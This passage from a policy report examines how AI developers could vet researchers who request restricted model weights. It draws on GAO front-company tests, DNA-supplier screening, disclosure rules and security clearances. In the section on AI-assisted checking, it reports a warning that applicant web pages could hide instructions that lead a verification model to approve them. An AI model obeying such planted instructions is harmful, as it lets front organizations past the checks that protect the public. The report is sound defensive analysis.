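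These numbers are a reason not to ask every requester for vouchers. A developer could reserve them for requests where a login and publications leave real doubt about whether the requester needs the weights or would be careful with data. If that were one request in five, the programme would need about 1,560 vouchers instead of 7,800. For a model that could help someone cause mass casualties, there should be few enough recipients for the developer to ask each for two vouchers, and to telephone every voucher instead of sending a form.

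## Can vetting detect front organizations and hidden foreign ties?

Two colleagues may honestly vouch for a researcher without knowing who really funds the researcher's institute, or that the researcher also has a paid post abroad. To find out whether the institute is a front organization, a developer has to investigate the institute itself. Finding an undisclosed affiliation requires investigating the researcher, because a genuine researcher who has one may work at a legitimate, famous university that may not know about it.

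### What a reviewer can look up

| Check | What it can prove | How a front can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | A legal body exists, and since when | Registers a real company |
| Ownership | Who controls the body on paper | Uses owners who act for somebody else |
| Premises | The site suits the work, and people work there | Rents and equips an office |
| Staff | Real researchers work for the body | Hires real researchers, who may not know its purpose |
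| Research history | The body did relevant work before it wanted the weights | Spends years doing that work |

A company's registration is quick to check but proves little, because almost anyone can register a company. Suppliers of made-to-order DNA face the same difficulty. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* asks whether registration is enough to accept a diagnostics start-up as a customer, and finds no consensus on what makes a customer legitimate.

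Ownership is more informative but harder to establish. Britain publishes the names of people who control more than a quarter of a company, while the United States has no comparable public register. A reviewer can ask who funds the organization and compare the names with government lists. Feldman and colleagues would exclude anyone on the US Treasury's list of sanctioned people or the Commerce Department's Entity List. But adversaries set up new fronts so that their names won't appear on any list.

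The other three checks are more expensive for a front organization to pass. An adversary can register a company for a few hundred dollars, but has to pay rent and salaries for a long time to imitate a working laboratory.

### Invented companies and radioactive material

The best evidence on these checks comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for the US Congress. Buyers of certain equipment containing radioactive material need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), or from a state that issues licences on its behalf. GAO has invented companies to see whether they could get a licence.

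#### The 2007 test

GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007) describes how its investigators set up two companies in late 2006 that existed only on paper, one in a state where NRC issues licences and one in a state that issues its own. The following February, they mailed nearly identical applications, using only public information. An NRC examiner telephoned nine days later, but only to have some mistakes corrected. The examiner also asked the company to certify that it would return its machines to its office between jobs. The investigators, who had no office, faxed a letter promising to do so, and the licence arrived about four weeks after they applied.

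The NRC already had 12 screening criteria, which suggested steps such as searching for the company online and confirming its registration. But examiners who saw no reason for suspicion could skip them, so the criteria were nearly useless against a competent front, which would avoid raising suspicion.

The state told the other company that its examiners would visit before deciding, and the investigators withdrew the application. They altered the permitted quantity on the licence they did have and sent copies to two suppliers. Both agreed to sell, and one offered a discount for a larger order. A supplier's representative said his company did not check with NRC whether the terms on a customer's licence were genuine.

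NRC suspended its licensing programme and issued new guidance on when examiners should visit or meet an applicant.

#### The 2016 report

GAO tried again in 2015 with three invented companies, this time leasing an office or warehouse for each. Investigators left the premises empty because they wanted the applications to fail. According to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), officials refused two of the companies after visiting and licensed the third.

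In North Dakota, the company claimed to work for the oil industry, but the truck it would have needed could not fit through the door, a state official said in the Center for Public Integrity's *A secret group easily bought the raw ingredients for a dirty bomb*. The investigators posing as applicants also had trouble inventing answers when officials asked about their earlier business experience, according to ASIS International's *Operation Radiation*.

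The Texas inspector saw an empty building too. The investigators assured him they would install security once they had the licence, and he gave them one on the spot. He had not questioned why the company was missing from the state's business register, and nobody else reviewed his decision. GAO altered a copy of the licence and got two suppliers to commit to sales that together exceeded the limit.

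GAO made five applications in the two tests, far too few to calculate a success rate. The only one that officials decided without planning a visit succeeded, and three of the other four failed. Unlike examiners in an office, inspectors who visited could check the company's story against its building and question the people there. The inspector in Texas missed the deception because he accepted promises instead of relying on what he could see.

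#### What the regulators changed

Texas dismissed two managers, retrained its staff and began requiring a supervisor to review every licence. NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation* says the agency told the states to stop presuming that applicants were acting in good faith. Since 2019, NRC guidance has required officials to visit every unknown applicant in person and ask about security.

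These reforms addressed how companies get a licence, but sellers could still accept a forged one. For GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators forged licences for shell companies. Two suppliers sold them radioactive material, which the investigators refused at delivery and had safely returned. NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* adds that the investigators used five companies, all with websites, and that a third order failed because somebody recognized the licence as a forgery. NRC staff drafted a rule requiring suppliers to verify such licences, but the commissioners split two to two in March 2024 and the rule lapsed. GAO still listed its recommendation as open in March 2026.

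A developer would repeat the suppliers' mistake if it accepted a PDF of a grant letter, an ethics approval or another developer's decision. It should confirm the document with the issuer, using contact details from an independent source. In a similar GAO test, investigators invented a law-enforcement agency and applied for surplus military equipment in its name. *Pentagon Logistics Agency Transferred Sensitive Military Surplus to GAO Sleeper Purchasers* (Government Executive, 2017) reports that officials approved the agency without ever telephoning it. Calling the number on the application would only have reached the investigators, so the officials needed to call a government body that would have known whether the agency existed.

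#### How far the tests carry

GAO's front companies were deliberately crude, so its tests show how to catch a careless front but are much less useful for catching a state that is willing to furnish an office, hire scientists and publish papers to get a model's weights. Inspecting premises also reveals less about AI researchers than about companies seeking radioactive material. An inspector can see whether a building has a secure store for the material, but a genuine interpretability laboratory may be six people with laptops who rent computing elsewhere.

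A visit to an AI laboratory should therefore focus on people and storage. The visitor could ask each researcher separately what they are working on, see where the weights would be kept, and find out who else can log in. Assuming 12 hours of staff time at $50 an hour and $900 of travel, a visit would cost $1,500. At that rate, a developer could visit 50 unfamiliar organizations for about $75,000 but could not sensibly visit 1,000. A live video tour would cost much less, though the applicant would control what the camera showed.

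### How DNA suppliers screen customers

Companies that make DNA to order screen far more customers than NRC does, and they must judge universities, start-ups and community laboratories around the world. Their situation is close to that of a developer sharing model weights, since neither can recall what it has sent. However, a DNA supplier can inspect each order for dangerous sequences and save its most thorough questions for the few customers who trigger an alert. A developer with a single restricted model can't single out requesters this way, because they all want the same file.

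*Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compares four sets of guidance from 2024. All four recommend confirming every customer's identity and, for customers who order a "sequence of concern", checking the institution, the customer's research history and the intended use. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* points out that the guidance leaves suppliers to decide how much evidence is enough, so the outcome depends heavily on each supplier's tolerance for risk. The guidance also lists warning signs that would apply to requests for model weights, including a purpose that does not fit the person's job and unusual requests for confidentiality.

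The non-profit IBBIS, which also runs the committee that handles Microsoft's restricted protein data, has turned this guidance into forms. An early draft expected established institutions to supply a biosafety officer's signature. IBBIS then learned that some highly reputable laboratories, including ones funded by the Institut Pasteur, have no formal approval process. The form now lets an unfamiliar institution, or one that cannot provide this approval, submit at least two other kinds of evidence, such as legal registration, safety training, a scientific mission or a government permit. A developer should copy this flexibility but not the exact rule, because an ambitious front could meet two of those conditions with a registration and a website.

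IBBIS also asks whether the customer will use the DNA or pass it to someone else. Resellers, contract laboratories and purchasing offices often order for other people. If asked the same question about model weights, an honest contractor would disclose a plan to give them to a client, but a dishonest one could lie.

#### Tests with false customers

In *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) tested 38 suppliers by placing orders related to dangerous agents, with the knowledge of law enforcement. The customer used a pseudonym, had no publications in molecular biology, and gave the address of a non-profit that had desks but no laboratory. Thirty-six suppliers shipped, and only one of them asked for evidence that a third party had authorized the work.

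The orders were legal, and several suppliers said afterwards that they could not demand authorization without losing customers to less careful competitors. Most suppliers didn't investigate this customer, so the test is not evidence that an investigation would have failed. A search for the customer's publications, or a question about the laboratory, would have raised doubts within minutes. A developer that is the only source of a model has less reason to fear losing customers, but it could also fail to investigate if its reviewers had too many requests to read.

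#### Can AI do the checking?

In *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models look up customers. They gave five models profiles of 41 researchers and tested each model with two sets of search tools. The models and two human experts checked affiliations, institutions, email domains and sanctions lists, and searched for relevant work.

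The best model reached the right conclusion in 90.2% of checks and the experts in 89.0%, which is no real difference in such a small sample. But a check by the best model cost $1.18 per customer, including a person's review of its findings, compared with $14.04 for a check by an expert. At Meta's early rate of 375 requests a week for OPT-175B, people would spend about 98 hours a week doing the checks themselves, or about eight hours reviewing the model's findings.

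But all the profiles were of honest people. When Acelas and colleagues added an invented customer from a fictitious company, eight of the ten set-ups confused the company with a real Belgian one that had an almost identical web address. The models found accurate information about the real company and used it to clear the fictitious one. All the tested models were released before November 2025, and newer ones may make this mistake less often. A developer can largely prevent it by having ordinary software compare the customer's full web address with one from an official register.

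Front organizations also write their own websites. Acelas and colleagues warn that a web page or application could contain hidden instructions that cause a model to approve the applicant. They would leave the decision to a person, which is sensible if that person reads the sources and not just the model's summary.

The US government plans to test DNA suppliers more regularly. Under a policy of 5 November 2026, scientists with federal life-science funding will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers, which must verify their customers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that NIST will test suppliers by trying to get past their checks, and that the policy takes full effect in October 2027. An AI developer could run a similar test without waiting for a government, by sending its own reviewers a few applications from invented organizations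 each year and recording how many they approve. This would measure false acceptances, which no developer has yet published for a gated release.

### When a genuine researcher has a second employer

Suppose Marta Hallström, the hypothetical postdoctoral researcher, spends two months each summer at a laboratory abroad, which pays her and expects her to share her methods. Her passport, university login, publications and references are all genuine. If she does not disclose the connection, a developer might find it on the laboratory's website or in a paper's funding acknowledgments. If it appears in neither place, the developer will probably never find out about it.

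The arrangement may also be harmless, since scientists often hold visiting posts and collaborate internationally. A developer needs to know whether the other employer could claim the weights, see them or put pressure on the researcher. An investigator for a security clearance can interview people about foreign contacts, but a developer mostly has to rely on declarations, public records and lists.

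#### Asking the researcher

US research-security policy relies on declarations by researchers. National Security Presidential Memorandum 33, which the first Trump administration issued in January 2021, directs funding agencies to make applicants disclose their paid and unpaid appointments at home and abroad, as well as other support for their research. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars people who take part in "malign foreign talent recruitment programs" from federally funded projects. In these programs, certain countries reward researchers for acts such as improperly transferring knowledge or hiding the arrangement.

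A declaration contains only what the researcher chooses to write. Its main use is as evidence that the researcher lied, if a hidden tie is later discovered. Agencies and universities can compare the form with publications and patents, and a researcher who knowingly left something out may lose funding or face prosecution. A developer has less power, but it could refuse future models to someone who made a false declaration. It could also accept the form that a federally funded researcher has already completed, which would save the applicant most of the work.

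NIH has examined the largest known set of cases. The journalist Jeffrey Mervis reported in *Pall of suspicion* (Science, 2023) that since 2018 the agency had asked universities about 246 scientists with possible undisclosed foreign ties, and that 103 of them had lost their jobs. NIH funds tens of thousands of investigators, so it asked about well under 1% of them. Nobody knows how many others had ties that left no public trace.

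#### Government vetting and lists

Britain vets some researchers before they arrive. Under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), students and researchers from most countries need a certificate from the Foreign Office to work on subjects with possible military uses. Applicants describe their education, employment, funding and planned research, and officials can compare the answers with intelligence that a developer could never see. In 2023 the Guardian reported that the Foreign Office had refused 1,104 Chinese applicants in 2022, up from 128 in 2020 and 13 in 2016. The rise doesn't show that applicants had become more dangerous, because the counts don't give a refusal rate and the scheme expanded in 2021 to cover researchers as well as students.

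An ATAS certificate would be useful evidence for a weight request, but it covers a particular project at a particular institution. British citizens and people from exempt countries, such as the United States and Japan, never have to apply for one, so they would have no certificate to show.

In January 2024, Canada published a list of just over 100 research organizations in China, Russia and Iran that it considers a risk because of their military or security connections. Researchers who apply for federal grants in sensitive fields, including AI, must attest that they are not currently affiliated with or funded by any of these organizations. The rule is clear and takes an honest applicant a minute or two to follow, but it does not cover ties to unlisted organizations or ties that have ended, even if they ended last month.

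The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a research organization in Canberra, launched its China Defence Universities Tracker in 2019. The tracker describes roughly 160 Chinese institutions and rates the risk that each could use research for military or security purposes. It includes reasons for its ratings, which makes it more useful to a reviewer than a list of names. But each rating covers a whole university, so it applies equally to a historian and a missile engineer who work there.

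| Method | What it can see | What it misses | How current it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| US disclosure forms | Ties that the researcher declares | Ties that leave no public record | The latest form or update |
| ATAS | The applicant's history, plus government intelligence | Citizens and exempt nationalities | The day of the decision |
| Canada's list | Declared current ties to named organizations | Past ties and unlisted organizations | First published in 2024 |
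| Australian tracker | An institution's known defence links | The individual's own work | Launched in 2019, so older entries need checking |

Sanctions lists also differ between countries. In the test by Acelas and colleagues, the AI models gave no clear answer in 7.5% of sanctions checks on Chinese customers, mainly because some countries had listed an institution and others had not. Carter and colleagues add that most countries have no sanctions list of their own, and that names in non-Latin scripts are especially hard to match. A match should therefore lead to questions, such as what the researcher did at the listed institution and whether anyone there still expects something from them.

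### The record of the China Initiative

In November 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute theft of trade secrets and spying for China. The department also charged academics with concealing Chinese posts or grants, often without alleging that they had passed on secrets. Guo, Aloe and Hao counted 77 cases with 148 defendants for MIT Technology Review in December 2021. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted by then, though many cases were still open.

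Several prosecutions of academics collapsed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in September 2021. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2022, after the Energy Department told them its rules had not required him to disclose the ties in question. A jury did convict the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, but for tax offences and false statements about his part in a Chinese talent programme, not for espionage.

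The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who led its national security division, said he had found no racial bias in its decisions but accepted that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the crossfire*, surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities and found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers. People with strong views may have been more likely to answer, but even a much lower figure would mean many innocent scientists were afraid.

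Defenders of disclosure rules reply that the rules need not single anyone out, because everyone can answer the same questions about every country. The government's 2022 guidance on the presidential memorandum also tells agencies to apply the memorandum without discrimination. This is a good reply to the charge that disclosure is unfair in itself. A scientist born in Ohio who hides a contract with a foreign military laboratory is as concerning as one born in Wuhan who does the same, and giving everyone the same form is the only method in the table that might catch both.

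Asking everyone the same questions does not guarantee equal scrutiny, however. Mervis reported that 81% of the scientists in the NIH cases identified as Asian. Chinese talent programmes recruited heavily among scientists of Chinese descent, which could explain part of that figure. But investigators also tend to find omissions where they look for them, and a professor who was just as careless about reporting an unpaid post in Toronto may have escaped notice.

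A developer could reduce this problem by checking declarations from a random sample of requesters as well as from those who seem suspicious. It should define affiliation precisely, with examples, and let people correct an omission before treating it as a lie. It should also ignore nationality, ancestry and ordinary co-authorship. If Hallström once wrote a paper with someone from an institution on the Canadian list, that does not mean she works there.

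### When the government chooses the users

The US government used nationality as its test on 12 June 2026, when it barred every foreign national from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and Anthropic switched both models off, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the order.

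Nationality is easy to check on a passport, but it is a poor substitute for the facts that matter. The order excluded both a Canadian hospital's security team and a foreign spy, but it would have allowed an American with a secret foreign contract.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, the government moved from excluding a category of people to approving particular organizations. It let Anthropic reopen Mythos 5 to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure. The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol model to about 20 customers the administration had approved, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI did not name the customers and said this kind of process should not become the norm. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were choosing companies one by one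 with "No law. No process. No oversight." The Commerce Department withdrew the original directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

Both companies were offering hosted access, so the government could still reverse its decision about a customer. Officials can also draw on intelligence that no developer has about front companies and hidden ties. That is a strong reason to ask a government for its view of each recipient when a model could help someone cause mass casualties.

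But an approved list is hard to trust if outsiders don't know how it works. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* later reported that companies were eager to join a "trusted partner" programme, which gives members early access to the most advanced models, but that people outside the administration were confused about it. If the rules for joining are unclear, an honest laboratory can't tell which evidence to gather or whether it has already failed, and a well-connected company may get in through its contacts. A government could publish who may apply, what they must submit, how long a decision takes and where to appeal without revealing its intelligence.

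## What would a security-clearance investigation add?

A developer would probably never learn that Marta Hallström, the hypothetical postdoctoral researcher, has an undisclosed summer job abroad. A government investigator would have a better chance, because they can obtain her financial records and question her landlord and former colleagues. Before the United States lets people see classified information, it carries out this kind of background investigation to judge how they are likely to behave.

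The comparison with model weights is imperfect because people with clearances mostly read secrets in guarded buildings and on monitored government networks, while an approved researcher would keep a downloaded model on a university's own computers.

### From sponsor to continuous vetting

*Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions*, a guide from the research organization RAND (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026), divides the security-clearance process into as many as six steps. The first is sponsorship, in which an applicant needs a job offer and a federal agency has to confirm that the job requires access to classified information.

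The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire about their homes, jobs, foreign travel and close associates, usually gives fingerprints, and signs releases that let investigators collect their records. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most federal background investigations. According to DCSA's *Investigations & Clearance Process*, an applicant who withholds or falsifies information may lose the job or face prosecution. Someone who lies on a developer's request form usually risks much less.

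The agency can let the applicant start work after a quick screening, while the investigation continues. About 80% of workers start this way, according to incomplete figures in *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials that oversees federal vetting. A gated release could not use this shortcut, because an applicant would already have the weights if the full investigation later found a problem.

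Investigators search records held by police, courts, employers, schools and creditors. They may also interview the applicant, and ask friends, neighbours and colleagues about the applicant's character. An adjudicator at the sponsoring agency then decides the case, using 13 published guidelines that cover matters such as foreign influence, debt, drinking, criminal conduct and past handling of protected information. Adjudicators weigh a person's whole history, so an old bankruptcy may matter less than a habit of ignoring creditors.

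The government used to reinvestigate people every few years, but DCSA ended these reinvestigations in June 2026, with a few exceptions, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). It now enrols people in continuous vetting, in which software regularly checks official and financial records and alerts security staff to changes. In February, DCSA (2026) announced that it was enrolling more contractors' employees in Rap Back, an FBI service that reports new arrests of people whose fingerprints are on file.

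### What the two main levels cost

Most clearances are at the Secret level. They require a Tier 3 investigation, which consists largely of automated checks, according to the University of Denver's *What's Included in a Secret Clearance Investigation?* (2021). Top Secret access requires a Tier 5 investigation, which includes far more interviews.

Under the prices in DCSA (2025), which took effect on 1 October 2026, a federal agency outside the Defense Department pays $455 for a Tier 3 investigation and $5,890 for Tier 5. Interviews account for much of the difference. DCSA charges $424 for a separately ordered interview with one person who knows the applicant. Continuous vetting costs $83.40 a year for each person enrolled.

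Between April and June 2026, investigations took an average of 57 days for moderate-risk posts, which include those with Secret access, and 82 days for high-risk posts, which include those with Top Secret access. The Performance Accountability Council wants to reduce these averages to 15 and 45 days. Applicants wait much longer for a decision. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site, reports that contractors' employees waited an average of 197 days for a Secret clearance and 243 days for Top Secret. At both levels, adjudication took longer than the investigation.

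The council put DCSA's backlog for that quarter at 121,000 cases in one report and more than 152,000 in the other. Follow-up cases from continuous-vetting alerts may explain much of the gap, since they tripled to 27,000 during the quarter. GAO found that agencies had missed their targets for nearly every phase of the process, and that the average time for a Top Secret clearance rose between 2022 and 2025. High-risk investigations have become faster since late 2025, but the growing backlog could slow them again.

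### Clearing 1,000 or 5,000 researchers

Suppose a federal agency agreed to sponsor everyone who wanted a restricted model. At current prices, it would pay DCSA the following amounts.

| | 1,000 applicants | 5,000 applicants | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 3, for Secret | $455,000 | $2.28 million | 197 days |
| Tier 5, for Top Secret | $5.89 million | $29.45 million | 243 days |
| One year of continuous vetting | $83,400 | $417,000 | None |

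These prices exclude adjudication, for which DCSA charges the Defense Department an extra $280 per Tier 3 case and $350 per Tier 5 case. Checks abroad add $990 per applicant. If 2,000 of the 5,000 applicants needed them, the agency would pay another $1.98 million, almost doubling the Tier 3 bill.

The waits would not grow in proportion to the number of applicants, since investigators work on many cases at once. Five thousand applicants would add about 4% to the lower estimate of the backlog. But during a researcher's eight-month wait for a Top Secret clearance, a comparable model might become free to download.

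Many of the 5,000 would be ineligible. Applicants must be US citizens. Federal regulations (eCFR) allow rare exceptions for foreigners with unusual skills that a government contract urgently needs, but never for Top Secret information. Walsh and colleagues say that current users of illegal drugs are generally ineligible, including people who use marijuana in states that permit it. Some criminal convictions also disqualify an applicant unless the agency grants a waiver. Dual citizens can apply, and there is no blacklist of countries. Meta approved recipients of OPT-175B in 49 countries, and a clearance requirement would have excluded most of the researchers outside the United States.

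### Why a developer cannot order an investigation

A developer could not buy these investigations, even with $30 million. DCSA takes orders through agreements with other government agencies, and only a federal agency can grant a clearance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023).

A company with classified contracts can request investigations only of its own employees and consultants, and only if they need classified information for that work. It may not build up a reserve of cleared staff. A company without a clearance cannot apply for one directly. The eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* requires a government agency or a cleared contractor to sponsor it. Officials then check whether foreign owners could control the company, and its senior managers need clearances too. These requirements would hinder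 a front organization, but Hallström works for a university and the weights she wants are not classified, so nobody could sponsor her.

The developer could ask whether a requester already has a clearance. A clearance would be useful evidence of past scrutiny, but a private company without access to the government's records cannot easily confirm one. The developer could also hire a private firm to check court, employment and credit records with the requester's consent. Such a firm cannot search intelligence files, and someone who lies to it is much less likely to face prosecution than someone who lies to a federal investigator.

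### Three insiders who had clearances

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, many years after he joined the agency, so an investigation when he was hired could not have found the crime. He paid $540,000 in cash for a house on a salary of less than $70,000. Colleagues noticed his wealth, but some believed it came from his wife's family. He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991, and the FBI arrested him in 1994. Regular financial checks might have caught him years earlier if someone had followed up on them.

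Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, copied many classified files and gave them to journalists in 2013. The Wall Street Journal reported that year on a government review of his 2011 reinvestigation. Investigators had not verified his account of an earlier security violation, and had obtained little information from anyone except his mother and girlfriend. More thorough work might have raised doubts about him. Continuous checks of police and credit records probably would not have, because he had no arrests and was not taking the files for money. Close monitoring of his computer would have been more likely to raise doubts, since he used software to copy files in bulk.

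By contrast, people had already seen warning signs about Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman who posted classified documents on Discord in 2022 and 2023. His school had suspended him in 2018 over remarks about weapons and racial threats. Supervisors later saw him looking at intelligence unrelated to his job. The Air Force's inspector general concluded that his unit might have acted sooner if it had known about concerns identified during the clearance process.

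Collecting information helps little if nobody acts on it. *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns* (Newhouse, 2026) describes similar findings by the Homeland Security Department's inspector general, though the department disputes that these employees went years without proper vetting. According to ClearanceJobs, contractors have also complained that DCSA gives no reliable timetable for resolving continuous-vetting alerts. Some of the people concerned still work in trusted positions.

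Monitoring the computers that Snowden and Teixeira used would have been the most useful form of monitoring in their cases. An agency can monitor computers on its own network, but a developer cannot monitor a university's server. An alert that a recipient has been arrested would help the developer only with decisions about future models, so continuous vetting is better suited to hosted access or a protected research environment.

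### Why the failure rate is unknown

Ames, Snowden and Teixeira are famous because they were caught, so their cases can't be used to estimate how often investigations fail. Larger collections of cases have the same problem, including Katherine Herbig's 2017 study for the Defense Department, which covered 209 Americans involved in espionage between 1947 and 2015. For comparison, ClearanceJobs reports that the 984,000 contractor employees in continuous vetting make up about a quarter of the people at the same stage of the programme, which implies a total of about 3.9 million.

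Dividing 209 by 3.9 million would not give a meaningful failure rate, because the figures cover different periods, some of the spies had no clearance, and nobody knows how many others escaped notice. A meaningful rate would also have to separate people whom investigators misjudged from people who changed afterwards. Measuring the benefit of investigations would require knowing how many rejected applicants would have betrayed secrets and how many adversaries never applied.

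A better estimate exists for the polygraph, which some intelligence and law-enforcement agencies use but most clearances do not require. In 2003, a committee of the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, including ten spies. If examiners set a fairly accurate test to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 innocent people would also fail. With a more lenient threshold, about 40 innocent people would fail, but eight of the spies would pass.

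These results do not measure the error rate of a full investigation, in which adjudicators combine many kinds of evidence. But a developer that refused every requester who had debts and close relatives abroad would also turn away many harmless scientists.

### The lighter check for dangerous pathogens

The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates US laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and toxins, is a closer match for weight requests. It covers university researchers, including many foreign citizens, and does not require them to have a clearance.

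Each registered laboratory names a responsible official, who requests access for the people who need it. Each person submits a form and fingerprints to the FBI, which does a security risk assessment by searching criminal, immigration, terrorism and other databases. Approval lasts up to three years, and laboratories must also do their own assessment of people who work with the most dangerous agents.

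The law sets out most of the grounds for refusal. They include a conviction or pending charge for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug use, a past commitment to a mental institution, a dishonourable discharge, and being in the country illegally. Citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism are also barred unless they are permanent US residents. The FBI can flag people whom it reasonably suspects of involvement in terrorism or of working for a foreign power.

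The FBI assesses a few thousand people a year, usually within several weeks, and refuses very few. People who know they would fail have little reason to apply, so the low refusal rate doesn't show that the check is useless, but it doesn't show that everyone approved is safe either. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an army laboratory, carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001, though he died in 2008 before any trial and some scientists still dispute the case against him. The government introduced these assessments after the attacks, and Ivins kept his access under them for several years. A panel led by a psychiatrist later found that his medical records contained ample reason to bar him, but the FBI's check searches for legal disqualifiers and does not include a therapist's notes.

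Fixed disqualifiers are much quicker to apply than the 13 clearance guidelines, and they leave less room for prejudice. For biological AI tools, Feldman and colleagues propose checking applicants against government lists and for convictions under biological-weapons laws. Such rules will stop few capable adversaries, who can usually find someone with a clean record to apply for them.

Congress would have to pass a law before the FBI could run such assessments for people who want model weights. A developer could copy other parts of the programme now by publishing its grounds for refusal and making approvals for future downloads expire after three years.

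### Vetting people who hold weights

RAND has also studied how AI developers should protect weights from theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) urges developers to authorize fewer people to access weights, keep all copies on a small number of monitored systems, and run insider-threat programmes to detect and stop staff who misuse their access. This advice is for developers' own organizations, and a gated release to thousands of researchers goes against most of it.

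Nevo and colleagues identify about 38 ways to attack a developer, and warn that weakness against one can be enough for a thief to succeed. Vetting people addresses only some of these attacks. A researcher with a Top Secret clearance may be trustworthy and still keep the weights on a server that a foreign intelligence service can break into.

Proposals differ on how much vetting people need. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that staff at leading AI laboratories would eventually need security clearances and constant monitoring. Feldman and colleagues propose that institutions vouch for researchers, which they say requires no new law. Their scheme would be far cheaper than security clearances and could start immediately, but universities rarely investigate a scientist's debts or foreign contacts when hiring.

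A full investigation makes sense only for a very small group. If a government were willing to sponsor 50 recipients of a model that could help someone cause mass casualties, Tier 5 investigations would cost $294,500, and continuous vetting another $4,170 a year. With so few people, the developer could also keep the weights in a monitored research environment and cut off someone's access as soon as an alert came in.

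## Whom do affiliation checks wrongly exclude?

A clearance requirement would openly exclude most researchers outside the United States. Simpler checks exclude people less visibly, because most depend on the requester having an employer the developer recognizes. An honest person with a good reason to study a model can fail these checks because they have no such employer.

### Where each group fails

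Suppose Marta Hallström, the hypothetical postdoctoral researcher, has a four-month gap between contracts. Her skills and project stay the same, but once her old university closes her account, she can't log in, receive a confirmation email or use the email address printed on her papers. If she applies again from her new job, she will probably pass, although the developer will know no more about her conduct than before.

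| Group | Where they fail | Evidence they may still have |
|---|---|---|
| Independent researchers | Email check, because they have no institutional address; signature, because nobody can sign for them | Publications, code, former collaborators |
| Staff of small non-profits and start-ups | Domain list, if the organization is new; signature, if the requester is the only person who can sign | Legal registration, a funder, public work |
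| People between jobs | Email or login, once the old account closes | Dates confirmed by the last employer, a contract for the next job |
| Students | Role check, if only senior staff can apply; publication check | A supervisor, a research plan |
| Researchers at unlisted institutions | Domain list, or a login page that does not offer their institution | A staff directory, a national accreditation register |

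Checking email addresses does not distinguish an honest independent researcher from a lone actor with false credentials, since both apply from a free address. NIH does not let investigators sign their own requests for genetic data, so a one-person non-profit has no one who can sign. But waiving this rule for tiny organizations would also help a front organization with a single employee.

### How much of the world the lists cover

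eduGAIN links national login federations, so that a researcher can use a university account to sign in to a service in another country. Vaghetti (2025), in *eduGAIN Update*, counted 83 federations and 6,184 identity providers, the login servers that confirm users' status, on 3 December 2025. Africa is less well covered. GÉANT (2025) reported in April of that year that five new members had brought the number of African countries in eduGAIN to 14, out of 54 on the continent.

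A researcher in one of the other 40 countries may still be covered by eduID.africa, a shared federation for institutions in countries that have not set up their own. A country's membership also does not mean that all its universities take part. In eduGAIN's records from October 2025, North Macedonia's federation had four identity providers, fewer than the country has universities.

Nobody can convert these counts into a share of researchers. GÉANT says eduGAIN's designers deliberately made it unable to count its users, to protect their privacy.

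The Research Organization Registry (ROR), a public list that gives each research organization an identifier, held 120,445 records in December 2025, including inactive and withdrawn ones (French, 2025, *ROR data release 2.0, plus ROR Annual Community Meeting*). That is about 19 times the number of identity providers in eduGAIN. Many of the listed organizations are companies, hospitals or government bodies, and one login server can serve several institutions, so the ratio is not a coverage rate. Still, it suggests that a developer who accepted only federated logins would turn away staff from most of the organizations on the list.

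The registry is also incomplete. ROR (2026) says it is still adding organizations, particularly from regions that research infrastructure has historically underrepresented. In its account of its annual meeting, ROR (2026) reports adding more than 8,000 records in 2025. Working out how many African or Asian institutions are still missing would require an independent count of those that exist.

The best available comparison for ORCID is by institutional ranking, not region. Employer-confirmed jobs are rare in ORCID records everywhere, but according to SCImago Lab's figures, they are about seven times rarer in the bottom quarter of its ranking than in the top quarter. Requiring one would therefore exclude nearly everyone, especially people at lower-ranked institutions.

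Honest researchers in Africa very likely fail login checks more often than those in Europe, but this is an inference from these figures, which measure institutions, countries and records. The size of the difference is unknown. A developer could measure it by recording, for each country, how many requesters fail at each step and how many of them it later approves on other evidence.

### What NTI's interviewees wanted

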